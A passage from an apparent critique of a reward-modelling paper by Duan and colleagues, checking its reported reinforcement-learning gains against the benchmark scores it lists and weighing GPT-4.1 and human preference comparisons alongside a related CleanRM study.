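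Duan and colleagues also used their 8-billion-parameter reward model for full reinforcement learning, without adding any flips. The paper reports that average accuracy across eight benchmarks rose by 12.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 6.6 points for a second Llama model. But the individual scores average out to smaller gains, from 67.5% to 75.0% (7.5 points) for the first model and from 62.1% to 62.3% (0.2 points) for the second. Four of the five competing reward models produced a higher average for the second model.

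Almost all of the first model's gain comes from two benchmarks. Its score rose from 32.6% to 72.0% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and from 66.5% to 83.3% on a reading comprehension test. Preference training is unlikely to have taught the model that many new facts, so the model may have started answering in a form that the scoring program could match.

Direct comparisons of its responses are more convincing. On Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's response in 50% of cases and the original model's in 22%. Two human experts compared 50 pairs and, on average, preferred the trained model's response 51% of the time and the original's 31% of the time. These results show that reinforcement learning with the new reward model improved the responses, but a plain reward model might have improved them as much.

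To test a correction for label errors at this stage, researchers need to train a plain and a corrected reward model on flipped labels, then run reinforcement learning with each. Pan and colleagues did this for CleanRM, and their results favoured the corrected reward model, but that model also had clean labels to learn from.
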